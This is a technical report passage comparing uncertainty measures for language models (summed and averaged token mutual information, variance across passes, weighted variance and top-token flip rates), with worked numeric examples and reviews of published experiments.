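An answer of T tokens has T values of MI, and judging the answer as a whole usually requires one number. Zhang and colleagues add the values up in TokUR. Malinin and Gales average them. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, average only the highest 7%. These choices can rank the same two answers differently:

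| Score (nats) | 100 tokens: five at 0.368, the rest at 0.0002 | 400 tokens: all at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| Mean | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Mean of the highest 7% | 0.263 | 0.005 |

In the first answer, the passes disagree sharply at a few tokens, perhaps in a name or a number, while in the second they disagree only slightly throughout. Summing over tokens ranks the second answer as more uncertain only because it is longer. Taking the mean ranks the first higher, but its 95 routine tokens pull the mean down. Averaging only the highest values largely avoids this.

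Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length on mathematics problems, using answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%.

| AUROC (%) | MATH500 (competition problems) | GSM8K (school arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of token MI | 79.7 | 71.8 |
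| Mean of token MI | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| Length of the answer alone | 76.3 | 65.7 |

On the competition problems, counting tokens works almost as well as summing MI, and much better than averaging it. Most of the sum's advantage over the mean there is probably because the model's wrong answers tend to be longer. On school arithmetic, the sum beats token count by six points, so disagreement between passes contributes more. The sum would be a poor choice for a task in which long answers are no more likely to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues divide by length when they use the scores to choose among several candidate answers.

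Riaz and colleagues had a different reason for concentrating on the highest values. They use a language model to write programs that search for better solutions to open mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square. Five LoRA adapters on a shared 8-billion-parameter model score each program, and training gives a bonus to programs they disagree on. Most of a program's tokens are brackets, indentation and keywords, on which the adapters agree trivially, so a plain mean would mostly measure the amount of boilerplate. The 7% figure is a rough choice based on another method, which found about 4% to 12% of tokens uncertain enough to reconsider.

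Their pilot runs also show that MI can vanish without the model solving anything. All five adapters trained on the same attempts with the same objective, and within two to three rounds they were nearly identical. The answer scores fell below 0.001, and the bonus no longer had any effect. Riaz and colleagues then added a penalty that pushes the adapters to respond to different directions in their input, which kept MI three to four orders of magnitude higher. With the full method, the best solution improved on three of the four test problems.

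The penalty is a sensible way to keep a search varied, but it raises mutual information by making the adapters differ, not by exposing new gaps in what the model has learned. The size of the score therefore partly reflects the strength of the penalty.

### Fixed weights or new weights at every token

The sum appears to have a theoretical justification in the chain rule of information theory. With y for the whole answer and y_<t for the tokens before position t, the rule is

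I(y; θ | x) = Σ_t E[ I(y_t; θ | y_<t, x) ]

where I stands for mutual information and the expectation is over the possible earlier tokens. Each term counts only what a token adds to the information that earlier tokens have already given about the model. Token scores that treat every pass as equally likely at every position ignore that earlier information.

Suppose context C occurs twice in a row, and one pass, with the same randomness throughout, produces both tokens. The MI at each position is 0.368 nats, so the sum is 0.736. But the first token already makes one of the two passes 90% likely, so the second adds only 0.146 nats, and the exact total is 0.514. The sum also exceeds 0.693 nats, the maximum uncertainty about a choice between two passes. In a longer answer, the sum would keep growing past this limit, which the exact value cannot exceed.

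Malinin and Gales show how to account for the earlier tokens. At position t, the mean prediction gives each pass a weight proportional to the probability it assigned to the text so far:

w_m ∝ Π_{s<t} p^(m)(y_s | y_<s, x)

After the first token in the example, these weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The exact calculation for a sequence also requires sampling texts from each model separately, which takes a lot of computation. They therefore average the token scores along texts that the whole ensemble generated together, which needs no extra sampling. They acknowledge that this average does not converge to the exact MI, however many texts it covers. The reverse measure does converge, because its definition already averages over texts from the mean prediction, and this is one of their main reasons for proposing it.

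TokUR assumes that the weights are drawn afresh at every token. This makes the sum exact, because the earlier tokens then provide no information about the weights used for the next one. In the example, there are then two separate choices of pass, each with up to 0.693 nats of uncertainty, and 0.736 is the correct total. But the score no longer describes uncertainty about one model.

A model can keep the same weights throughout while generating text one token at a time. The weights w_m above achieve this and require only a running probability for each pass, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the problem when they argue that the two are incompatible. They also prove that the summed score of a sampled answer equals, on average, the uncertainty for the question as a whole, provided the answers are random samples from the averaged prediction. In their main experiments, however, the unperturbed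 model generates the answer by always choosing the most probable token, so the proof does not cover the scores they report.

The experiments better support treating tokens separately. When Zhang and colleagues used TokUR to choose among many answers to the MATH500 problems, redrawing the weights led to higher accuracy than sharing them. Malinin and Gales found something similar with ensembles of separately trained models. Averaging at each token gave slightly better English–German translations than averaging over whole sequences, scoring 30.1 against 29.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. In speech recognition, averaging at each token lowered the share of wrong words from 4.5% to 4.2% on clear recordings and from 12.6% to 11.3% on harder ones. Malinin and Gales suggest that this is because the search for a good output also proceeds token by token.

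The difference was much larger when they used the scores to detect unfamiliar input. They gave ten English-to-German translation models French sentences, which the models tended to copy into the output with high confidence. Entropy was therefore usually lower for French than for English, and its AUROC for detecting French was only 26%. The mean of the token MI scores reached 63%, because the models still disagreed more on French than on English even while copying. The reverse measure reached 72%.

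When Malinin and Gales computed MI from the sequence-weighted mean prediction, its AUROC fell to 23%, probably because the weights concentrate on one or two models after a long text. The mean prediction then reflects only those models, so subtracting the average entropy of all ten no longer isolates disagreement. The simpler calculation is therefore often better in practice, even though it does not give the mutual information of the sequence.

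### The reduction in uncertainty that the model expects

Some researchers object that MI lacks properties that any measure of uncertainty should have. A more direct question is how well MI estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could remove. That part is the entropy of the current prediction minus the entropy of the prediction after unlimited further data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains why MI can be a poor estimate of this difference.

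The rationale for the estimate assumes that enough data would eventually single out one setting of the weights. The current posterior gives the probability that each setting is the one. If those probabilities are right, the average entropy of the passes is the expected entropy once that data has been seen, and MI is the expected reduction in entropy. In effect, the calculation uses the current posterior to simulate the data the model has not yet seen.

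If the beliefs are wrong, the simulated data are wrong too. More data would make the model almost certain that "Sweden" completes "Vänern is the largest lake in ___", bringing the entropy near zero. If the passes are those of context C, the true reduction in entropy is about 0.69 nats, almost twice the MI of 0.368, because neither pass is as certain as the final model would be. The true reduction is the same with the passes of context A, but MI is only 0.0002.

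MI can also be too high. Suppose two overconfident passes on "Vänern is ___" give "a" and "the" probabilities of 0.99/0.01 and 0.01/0.99, and that more data would lead to an even split. The MI is 0.637 nats, but more data would not reduce the entropy of the mean prediction, which is already an even split. More data can even increase entropy, when a model is confidently wrong and new examples make it less sure. MI cannot reflect such an increase because it is never negative.

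Bickford Smith and colleagues measured how far MI falls from the reduction in entropy that unlimited data would bring. They used two toy problems, one with discrete data and one with continuous data, in which they could calculate the posterior exactly and the model was certain to converge on the true process given enough data. They computed MI after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and repeated the experiment 50 times. The error could be large with few observations, and it shrank as observations accumulated. Because the model and the calculations were correct, the error came only from the shortage of data. This is a serious weakness in a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because MI is least accurate when data are scarce and that uncertainty is high.

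They also compared MI with plain entropy on active-learning problems from earlier studies. Entropy tended to be the better estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, because using it amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will eventually disappear. Yet choosing examples by MI produced more accurate models than choosing them by entropy.

Their explanation is that active learning depends on short-run gains in information. A good training example is immediately informative about the parameters, and MI also estimates how informative the next observation will be about them. In the toy problems, MI tracked this short-run gain more closely than the long-run reduction in uncertainty, although Bickford Smith and colleagues do not claim that it always will. MI's success in choosing training examples is therefore not evidence that it measures how much a model has left to learn. Language models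 are also much further from ideal conditions than the toy problems are, because their passes do not come from an exact posterior.

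## Variance across passes, and how it differs from mutual information

A simpler measure of disagreement is the conditional variance, which is the variance across passes of the probability given to one chosen token. Like MI, it is zero when the passes agree and usually grows as they move apart. But it gives far less weight to improbable tokens, which make up nearly all of a language model's vocabulary at any given position.

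### The two parts of a token's variance

Let Y equal 1 if the chosen token comes next and 0 if another token does. Let p be the probability that a pass gives the token, and μ the average of p over all passes. Under the mean prediction, Y has a variance of μ(1 − μ). The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

where E is the average over passes. The term E[p(1 − p)] is the randomness that would remain if we knew which pass to trust, and Var(p) is the disagreement between passes. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, use E[p(1 − p)] to measure aleatoric uncertainty and Var(p) to measure epistemic uncertainty. For the first token in contexts A to C, the three quantities are:

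| Context | Probability in the two kinds of pass | Total, μ(1 − μ) | Within passes, E[p(1 − p)] | Between passes, Var(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.2500 | 0.2499 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.1875 | 0.1475 | 0.0400 |
| C | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2500 | 0.0900 | 0.1600 |

Disagreement accounts for 64% of the total variance in context C, 21% in B and 0.04% in A.

The term "conditional variance" can refer to either part. Statisticians use it for the variance of an outcome given something else. Given which pass produced the outcome, the average conditional variance is E[p(1 − p)], and Sale and colleagues use the term this way, as does Kirsch (2024) in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. In this report, the variance is conditional on the text, and the term means Var(p), the variance of a token's probability across passes. Confusing the two would reverse the ranking of the three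 contexts.

Ruffenach also uses "conditional variance" to mean Var(p). His deterministic baseline had a conditional variance of exactly zero, even though its predictions were uncertain. E[p(1 − p)] would have been positive.

### One token, a sum or an average

Every token in the vocabulary has its own variance, and there are several ways to reduce them to one number. Sale and colleagues add them up. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, average them over all classes. It is also possible to report the variance of a single token. The choice changes the result by orders of magnitude. In context B, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens of which all but two have zero probability, the results are:

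| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| First token alone | 0.04 |
| Sum over the vocabulary | 0.08 |
| Average over the vocabulary | 0.0000016 |

The sum is always below 1, because the total variances μ(1 − μ) of all the tokens add up to less than 1. The average over 50,000 tokens is therefore below 0.00002, however strongly the passes disagree. An average of 0.000005 corresponds to a sum of 0.25, about three times the disagreement in context B, though it may look like near-perfect agreement.

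The average also depends on vocabulary size. If a second model had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its passes disagreed in exactly the same way, its score would be half as large. The sum does not have this problem, so it is better for comparing models with different vocabularies.

A natural choice for measuring single-token variance is the most probable token in the mean prediction, which stays the same for all passes. Using the highest probability in each pass, whichever token it belongs to, can hide the disagreement completely. In context C, the highest probability is 0.9 in every pass, so its variance is zero, although half the passes favour one token and half the other.

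A smaller difference comes from the variance formula. Smith and Gal divide the sum of squared deviations by M, the number of passes. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) divides by M − 1, the usual correction when estimating a variance from a sample. Dividing by M − 1 makes the variance about 3% larger with 30 passes and twice as large with two. The values here use M, which matches MI computed from the same passes.

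### From entropy to variance

MI and the variances are closely related when the passes are similar. Toure and Stephens show this by approximating the entropy of each pass around the mean prediction. Let μ_k be the mean probability of token k, and suppose that a pass gives it μ_k + d_k instead. The first derivative of entropy with respect to that probability is −1 − ln μ_k and the second is −1/μ_k, so up to second order

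H(p) ≈ H(p̄) − Σ_k (1 + ln μ_k) d_k − ½ Σ_k d_k² / μ_k

There are no products of deviations for different tokens, because entropy is a sum in which each term depends on one token only. Now average over the passes. The deviations d_k average to zero, which removes the middle term, and their squares average to Var(p_k):

(1/M) Σ_m H(p^(m)) ≈ H(p̄) − ½ Σ_k Var(p_k) / μ_k

Subtracting this average from H(p̄) gives

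MI ≈ ½ Σ_k Var(p_k) / μ_k

To this order, MI is a weighted sum of the variances, and each token's weight is inversely proportional to its mean probability. In context B, both tokens have a variance of 0.04. The formula gives ½ (0.04/0.75 + 0.04/0.25) = 0.107 nats, compared with an exact MI of 0.119. The less probable token contributes three quarters of this estimate.

With only two possible tokens, the formula simplifies to ½ Var(p) / [μ(1 − μ)], so MI is about half the share of total variance that comes from disagreement. In context B that share is 21%, which again gives an MI of about 0.107.

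Reversing the order of the distributions in the KL divergence doesn't change this leading term, so the average KL divergence between pairs of passes is about twice the MI when the passes are close together, as Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) prove in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. In context C, where the passes are far apart, the ratio is 2.4.

### The version without weights

Smith and Gal had earlier looked for a link between variance and MI to explain a practical success. Other researchers had used variance, without much theoretical justification, to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Smith and Gal replaced ln p in the formula for MI with p − 1, the start of its series expansion, and obtained

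MI ≈ Σ_k Var(p_k)

Smith and Gal approximated ln p by p − 1 and concluded that variance is the leading term of MI, up to a constant factor. But this approximation is accurate only when p is close to 1. At p = 0.01, ln p is −4.6 and p − 1 is −0.99. Toure and Stephens trace the missing weights to this step, since the weights come from approximating the entropy as a whole rather than just the logarithm.

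The difference is easy to miss with evenly balanced predictions, but it can be large elsewhere:

| Pass distributions | Summed variance | Weighted formula (nats) | Exact MI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51/0.49 and 0.49/0.51 (context A) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.03/0.97 and 0.01/0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 |
| 0.95/0.05 and 0.55/0.45 (context B) | 0.08 | 0.107 | 0.119 |
| 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 (context C) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.368 |

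In both of the top two rows, the first token's probability differs by 0.02 between passes, so its variance is 0.0001. MI is 13 times higher in the second row because it is sensitive to proportional differences, whereas variance measures only absolute ones. The probability increases by 4% in the first row, from 0.49 to 0.51, and triples in the second, from 0.01 to 0.03.

With two classes, the weighted formula equals the summed variance multiplied by 1/[4μ(1 − μ)]. This factor is 1 at μ = 0.5, which is why the two agree in contexts A and C. It rises to 1.3 at μ = 0.75 and 25 at μ = 0.99. Smith and Gal's main real-world test had two classes, photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, so the missing weights mattered only for confident predictions. Omitting the weights matters much more with a language model's vocabulary, where a token with a mean probability of 0.00002 has a weight of 25,000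 in the sum for MI.

Kirsch derives another link, for continuous outcomes whose predictions are approximately bell-shaped:

MI ≈ ½ ln (1 + variance between passes / average variance within passes)

For the first token of context B, the formula gives 0.120 nats, almost exactly the MI. For context C it gives 0.511, well above the true 0.368, and it would grow without limit if the passes became more certain. The formula is only a rough guide because tokens are not continuous quantities, but it shows the same pattern as the weighted sum. MI depends on how large the disagreement is relative to the randomness within passes, and raw variance does not account for that randomness. The formula is not an upper bound on MI in general, although Kirsch presents it as one. If two bell curves have the same centre and different widths, the formula gives zero, but MI is positive because the predictions differ.

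### Why improbable tokens hardly affect raw variance

The law of total variance limits how large a token's variance can be. Since E[p(1 − p)] is never negative, Var(p) cannot exceed μ(1 − μ). The variance is therefore at most 0.0099 for a token with a mean probability of 0.01, and at most 0.000001 for one with a mean probability of one in a million. Toure and Stephens call this boundary suppression, because the variance has to approach zero as the mean probability nears the boundaries at 0 and 1.

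Suppose two passes both give "the" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over a hundred surnames, with no surname shared between the passes. The summed variance is 0.00005, a quarter of its value in context A, where the passes barely disagree. The MI is 0.069 nats, about 350 times its value in context A. The variance is tiny because it squares each difference, and each difference is only 0.001.

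If each pass instead put the whole 0.1 on a single surname, with a different surname in each pass, the summed variance would be a hundred times larger, at 0.005, but the MI would still be 0.069 nats. Spreading the disputed probability over more tokens therefore lowers the summed variance but not the MI, which depends on how much probability is in dispute. This is an advantage of MI for language models, where a single disagreement can be spread over many tokens.

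Dividing by μ largely corrects the suppression. Toure and Stephens point out that a token's weighted term, Var(p)/(2μ), can be as large as (1 − μ)/2, which approaches ½ for improbable tokens. With few passes, however, the term cannot get that high, because the probability in any one of M passes is at most M times the mean. This limits the term to (M − 1)μ/2, which is 0.145 for μ = 0.01 and 30 passes. An improbable token can make a large contribution only if at least one pass gives it a substantial probability.

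The extra weight that mutual information gives to improbable tokens is useful if those tokens matter. Toure and Stephens had medical diagnosis in mind, where the rare class may be the dangerous one. In a text generator that will write "the" nine times out of ten, disagreement over the surnames has less practical effect, and a low variance may describe the model's uncertainty well enough.

Unlike a single MI value, the weighted terms also show which tokens the passes disagree about. Toure and Stephens compared two kinds of error in grading retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. In one, the model mistook the most serious grade for a healthy eye, and in the other, for the next most serious grade. The average MI was almost the same, at 0.024 and 0.027 nats, but the passes disagreed about different grades.

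MI can also be broken down exactly by token. Token k contributes the average over passes of p_k ln(p_k/μ_k), and these contributions add up to MI. In context B, they are 0.027 and 0.092 nats. Toure and Stephens prefer the weighted variance because the exact contribution still tends to zero as a token becomes improbable. If only MI is needed, the exact formula takes no more work than the approximation, which is mainly useful for understanding how the measures are related.

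### When the approximation fails

The expansion assumes that the passes stay close to the mean prediction, so it can be badly wrong when a few passes give a token much more probability than the rest. Suppose one pass in ten gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the other nine give it zero. The token's mean probability is 0.01 and its variance is 0.0009, so its weighted term is 0.045 nats. Its exact contribution to MI is 0.023 nats, about half as much.

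Adding the next term of the expansion might seem the obvious remedy:

MI ≈ ½ Σ_k Var(p_k)/μ_k − (1/6) Σ_k m₃,k/μ_k²

Here m₃,k is the average cubed deviation of token k's probability from its mean, which is positive when a few passes are far above the others. In the example, it is 0.000072, and the correction changes the token's contribution from 0.045 to −0.075 nats, which is impossible. Toure and Stephens therefore use the extra term only as a warning. They compute its size relative to the weighted variance,

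ρ_k = |m₃,k| / [3 μ_k Var(p_k)]

and treat a token's score as unreliable if ρ_k is above 0.3. In the example it is 2.7. They describe 0.3 as a practical tolerance, to be adjusted to the task.

This check detects lopsided disagreement but can miss errors when the passes are spread symmetrically about their mean. Two passes always lie at equal distances on either side of their mean, so ρ_k is zero for every token, however far apart the passes are. In context C, the approximation is 13% too low, and the check misses the error. It would also miss the error if each of two passes were certain of a different token, where the approximation would give 0.5 nats instead of 0.693.

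The approximation worked well overall on the retinal photographs. Toure and Stephens ran a Bayesian network 30 times on each of 7,948 test images, which it sorted into four grades. The weighted sum and the exact MI had a correlation of 0.988 and ranked the images almost identically. Over 94% of images passed the check for the two mild grades, but only 82% and 63% passed for the two serious grades, which were rarer. The 63% figure is doubtful, because Toure and Stephens also report that 68% to 75% passed at a stricter threshold of 0.1, and more images cannot pass when the threshold is stricter.

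The fit also depends on the number of classes and on the method that produces the passes. With ten classes and a network that Toure and Stephens trained from scratch, the weighted sum was within 2% of MI. With a hundred classes, it was 1.17 times MI for the same type of network and 1.89 times MI for Monte Carlo dropout. Toure and Stephens warn that the excess can grow with the square of the number of classes.

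With M passes, the weighted sum cannot exceed (M − 1)/2 and MI cannot exceed ln M, however large the vocabulary. For ten passes, these limits are 4.5 and 2.3 nats. The weighted sum can still be a poor approximation of MI for a language model, so it is no substitute for computing MI directly.

### Does the choice matter in practice?

Variance and MI often perform similarly when used to judge a prediction as a whole. Sale and colleagues trained five networks on images of clothing and tested whether disagreement among them could be used to detect images of other kinds. The AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 88.2% with summed variance and 89.5% with MI. For Japanese characters, it was 95.9% with variance and 96.9% with MI. When networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles were tested on house numbers, it was 76.1% with variance and 76.0% with MI. Only the gap for Japanese characters,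 one percentage point, was larger than the variation between training runs.

Toure and Stephens found somewhat larger gaps, in the same order on both of their tests:

| AUROC (%) | Clothing against Japanese characters | Adult intensive-care records against newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Summed variance | 71.0 | 77.8 |
| MI | 72.4 | 80.2 |
| Weighted variance | 73.5 | 81.5 |

The weighted sum beats MI even though it only approximates it. On the clothing task, Toure and Stephens attribute this to the approximation error. The weighted sum overestimates MI most when disagreement is lopsided, and unfamiliar images produced more lopsided disagreement, so the error happens to raise their scores more than those of familiar images.

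The weights make a much bigger difference when the score covers only certain classes. In the eye-disease study, a system sends its most uncertain cases to a doctor and decides the rest itself. Toure and Stephens measured how often it called a serious case harmless among those it kept, averaged over different numbers of referrals. Lower values are better:

| Score used to choose referrals | Average rate of missed serious cases |
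|---|---|
| Summed variance, all grades | 0.457 |
| MI | 0.436 |
| Summed variance, serious grades only | 0.650 |
| Weighted variance, serious grades only | 0.327 |

Raw variance performed worse over the serious grades alone than over all grades. The most serious grade had a mean probability of only about 0.06, so its variance was low even when the passes disagreed about it. Dividing the variance by the mean halved the error.

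The advantage depended on the source of randomness. Toure and Stephens's best measure, the larger of the two weighted variances for the serious grades, scored 0.285 with the Bayesian network. With Monte Carlo dropout it scored 0.419, barely better than MI at 0.425. They found that the type of posterior approximation affected the results at least as much as the choice of measure.

All these tests used image or patient data with at most ten classes. Raw variance may do worse on next-token prediction, where far more of the classes are improbable, but we cannot tell from these tests.

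### Conflict or ignorance?

Some researchers argue that neither performance on such tasks nor information theory is enough to justify a measure, and that it should satisfy certain axioms. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, proposed a list and concluded that MI fails it. Four of their axioms concern how a measure of epistemic uncertainty should respond to different sets of passes:

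| Requirement | MI | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero if all passes agree | Yes | Yes |
| Highest if all possible distributions are equally likely | No | No |
| Does not fall if the passes spread out around the same mean | Yes | Yes |
| Unchanged if every pass shifts by the same amount | No | Yes |

Their main objection concerns the second requirement. A Bayesian who knows nothing about a probability often treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Wimmer and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should be highest in this state, but the MI is only 0.19 nats. MI reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when half the passes give a probability of 0 and the other half give 1. That state excludes every value in between, so it arguably reflects more knowledge. They conclude that MI measures conflict between predictions and is a poor measure of ignorance.

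This is a fair description of MI, but it also applies to variance. Both measures are largest when the passes are as far apart as possible. The variance is 0.25 when the passes are split evenly between 0 and 1, but only 0.083 when all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. In *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that variance also fails the requirement that uncertainty be largest when all values are equally likely, and they call this requirement hard to satisfy and controversial.

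Wimmer and colleagues also tested MI on ensembles of ten networks that classified increasingly blurred images. They expected MI to rise, but it stayed low even when they shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels and accuracy fell sharply. The result fits the view that MI measures conflict. However, it is weak evidence that MI failed to detect epistemic uncertainty, because blurring destroys information that no amount of training could restore, so much of the added uncertainty is aleatoric.

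Wimmer and colleagues were mistaken in claiming that MI fails the third requirement because it can fall when the passes spread out around the same mean. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, which shares four of its five authors with their paper, corrects this with a short proof. The KL divergence from the mean prediction is convex in the pass distribution, so replacing one pass with several that average to it cannot reduce the average divergence. Toure and Stephens still repeat the old claim in 2026 and count the requirement as an advantage of their weighted variance over MI.

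The fourth requirement is therefore the only real difference between the two measures of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues compare a state in which all probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 are equally likely with one in which the range is 0.45 to 0.85. They argue that the model knows equally much in both cases because the ranges have the same width. The variance is the same, but MI is higher for the second range. They give MI values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, which overstates the increase. The formula for MI gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits (0.027 and 0.030 nats), an increase of 11%.

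The effect is much stronger near the boundary. If the passes with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 both shift down by 0.48, to 0.03 and 0.01, MI rises 13-fold. Sale and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because a measure of knowledge should not depend on where the probabilities lie. Toure and Stephens regard it as a benefit, because it stops the score from vanishing for rare classes. The two positions are incompatible, since any measure that gives extra weight to differences between small probabilities depends on where the probabilities lie.

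### Two measures from two losses

Alamri and colleagues argue that researchers should derive uncertainty measures from the loss, the penalty by which we judge predictions, rather than choose them by axioms. Sale and colleagues had already described this link. Suppose a forecaster knows the pass distributions but not which pass is right. The best forecast is then the mean prediction. Learning which pass is right lowers the expected loss, and the size of that drop is the epistemic uncertainty.

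Context B shows how this works for two common losses. The log loss is −ln of the probability given to the token that occurs, and the squared loss for the first token is the squared difference between its predicted probability and the outcome, 1 or 0:

| Expected loss in context B | Forecasting the mean | Knowing the right pass | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.562 | 0.443 | 0.119 (MI) |
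| Squared loss, first token | 0.1875 | 0.1475 | 0.04 (variance) |

Alamri and colleagues derive both measures from a more general result. They evaluate the true distribution p* by its expected loss on tokens drawn from the passes. For log loss, this splits into three terms:

−Σ_v p̄(v) ln p*(v) = KL(p̄ ‖ p*) + MI + (1/M) Σ_m H(p^(m))

We can compute mutual information (MI) and the average entropy from the passes alone, but not the divergence of the mean prediction from the true distribution p*, because p* is unknown. With squared loss, the same method gives variance instead of MI.

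The loss also determines how heavily each token's variance is weighted, through the curvature of a corresponding convex function φ. To second order, a token contributes ½ φ″(μ) Var(p) to the epistemic term. For log loss, φ″(μ) is 1/μ, which gives the weighted variance derived above. For squared loss, it is 2 at every probability, which gives the plain variance.

Alamri and colleagues therefore take the fourth requirement to mean that the loss must be squared loss. Equal distances in probability count equally under squared loss, but log loss is closer to measuring distance in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Two passes at 0.49 and 0.51 are only 0.08 apart in log-odds. Shifting both down by 0.48, to 0.01 and 0.03, keeps them equally far apart in probability but increases their distance in log-odds to 1.12.

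They answer the objection about ignorance in a similar way. They define epistemic uncertainty by how far the passes are from the mean across passes, so a split between 0 and 1 should score higher than an even spread. This makes the definition consistent but does not show that it captures ignorance. Someone who thinks an even spread represents knowing less will reject the definition.

Whether disagreement counts as epistemic can also depend on how people use the passes. If a developer will deploy one of several models but has not decided which, the models' disagreement is uncertainty about that choice. If the developer deploys their average, no choice remains, and Alamri and colleagues count the same disagreement, calculated the same way, as part of the average model's own entropy.

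Their approach at least turns a dispute about axioms into a practical question about which errors matter. Language models learn by minimising log loss, so MI measures disagreement in the same units as the training objective. Squared loss may suit a system that acts on a single probability, such as the probability of "yes" to a yes-or-no question, if an error of 0.02 is equally serious at 1% and at 50%. But if "yes" means that a patient has a rare but dangerous disease, the difference between 1% and 3% could change the treatment, and plain variance would understate that difference.

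## How often the top prediction changes between passes

The flip rate records only whether the most probable token changes between passes, while MI and variance measure how far the probabilities move. This is useful in practice because software that always picks the most probable token writes the same text until a flip occurs. But the flip rate doesn't register changes that leave the same token on top, and it counts a switch between two almost equally probable tokens as a full disagreement.

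### Three ways to count flips

Counting flips requires something to compare each pass with. Let top(p) be the most probable token in distribution p, let p^(0) be the model's ordinary prediction with the randomness off, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. There are three natural definitions:

| Comparison | Flip rate at one position |
|---|---|
| Each pass with the mean prediction | (1/M) Σ_m 1[top(p^(m)) ≠ top(p̄)] |
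| Each pass with a noise-free run | (1/M) Σ_m 1[top(p^(m)) ≠ top(p^(0))] |
| Each pass with every other pass | 2/(M(M − 1)) Σ_{m<n} 1[top(p^(m)) ≠ top(p^(n))] |

Suppose the top prediction is "Sweden" in eight of ten passes and "Norway" in the other two, and both the mean prediction and the noise-free run rank "Sweden" first. The flip rate is 20% if each pass is compared with the mean prediction or with the noise-free run. It is 36% if the passes are compared with each other, because 16 of the 45 pairs differ.

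The rate at which two passes disagree on the top token is always between one and two times the share of passes whose top token differs from the most common one. A reported flip rate is therefore ambiguous unless the comparison is specified. Ruffenach reports a rate of 27.6% for one of his models without specifying it. If he compared passes with one another, as few as 13.8% of them may have differed from the most common choice.

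The definitions can also give flip rates that differ much more than this. Suppose half the passes give tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, and the other half swap A and B. C has the highest mean probability, at 0.45 against 0.275 for each of the others, although it is not the top token in any pass. The flip rate against the mean is therefore 100%, but two passes drawn at random have different top tokens only half the time.

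Comparing each pass with a noise-free run can mislead if the noise pushes every pass the same way. If the ordinary model puts "Sweden" first and every noisy pass puts "Norway" first, the flip rate is 100% against the noise-free run but zero between passes. The high rate then reflects a bias that the noise introduced rather than disagreement among the passes. A noise-free run is still a sensible reference when the system takes its answer from that run, but ensembles of separately trained models don't have one.

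The flip rate resembles an older statistic, the variation ratio, which Yarin Gal adapted to stochastic passes and which Smith and Gal list among the more ad hoc measures of uncertainty. In Gal's version, each pass contributes one token drawn at random from its distribution. If the commonest token c comes up f times in M draws, then

variation ratio = 1 − f/M

With many passes, the variation ratio of the sampled tokens approaches 1 − p̄(c), so it includes aleatoric uncertainty. A deterministic model that gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "the" 0.4 has a variation ratio of about 0.4, even though its top token never changes. If we take the most probable token from each pass instead of sampling one, the same formula gives a flip rate relative to the most common top token. This flip rate is zero for the deterministic model.

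### Noise has to exceed the margin

Let g be the margin in the noise-free run, the gap in log-probability between its two most probable tokens. If the noise changes the margin by Δ, the runner-up overtakes the leader when Δ is below −g. For normally distributed noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, this happens with probability Φ(−g/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

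| Margin divided by noise, g/s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flip | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

Much of the evidence on flips comes from quantization, which saves memory by rounding a model's numbers to fewer bits. In *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights and activations of two diffusion language models to four bits. Such models fill in tokens in a flexible order rather than strictly left to right. For each token chosen, they checked whether the full-precision model would have chosen the same one given the same partly finished text. When the margin was below 0.1 nats, 47% of choices flipped in one model and 51% in the other. With s fitted to the data, the normal formula was off by an average of only 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points across margins.

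The formula works less well for some other models. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applied it to reward models, which score the quality of answers, and the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and quantization method. When ordinary language models acted as judges, it predicted too few flips in two of six cases. The worst prediction was a flip rate of 23.6%, against an actual rate of 37.6%, because these models flipped even at margins three to five times the noise scale. Large disturbances were evidently more common than a normal distribution would produce.

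Over a whole text, the flip rate depends on how many positions have margins near zero. Let ρ be the density of margins at zero, the share of positions per nat of margin. A shift of size |Δ| can flip only the positions with margins below |Δ|, which are roughly a share ρ|Δ| of the total. If half the shifts favour the runner-up, then

flip rate ≈ ½ ρ E|Δ|

where E|Δ| is the average size of the shift. Felicio estimated a density of about 0.1 per nat for the model Gemma-3-4B. With shifts averaging 0.4 nats, that gives a flip rate of 2%.

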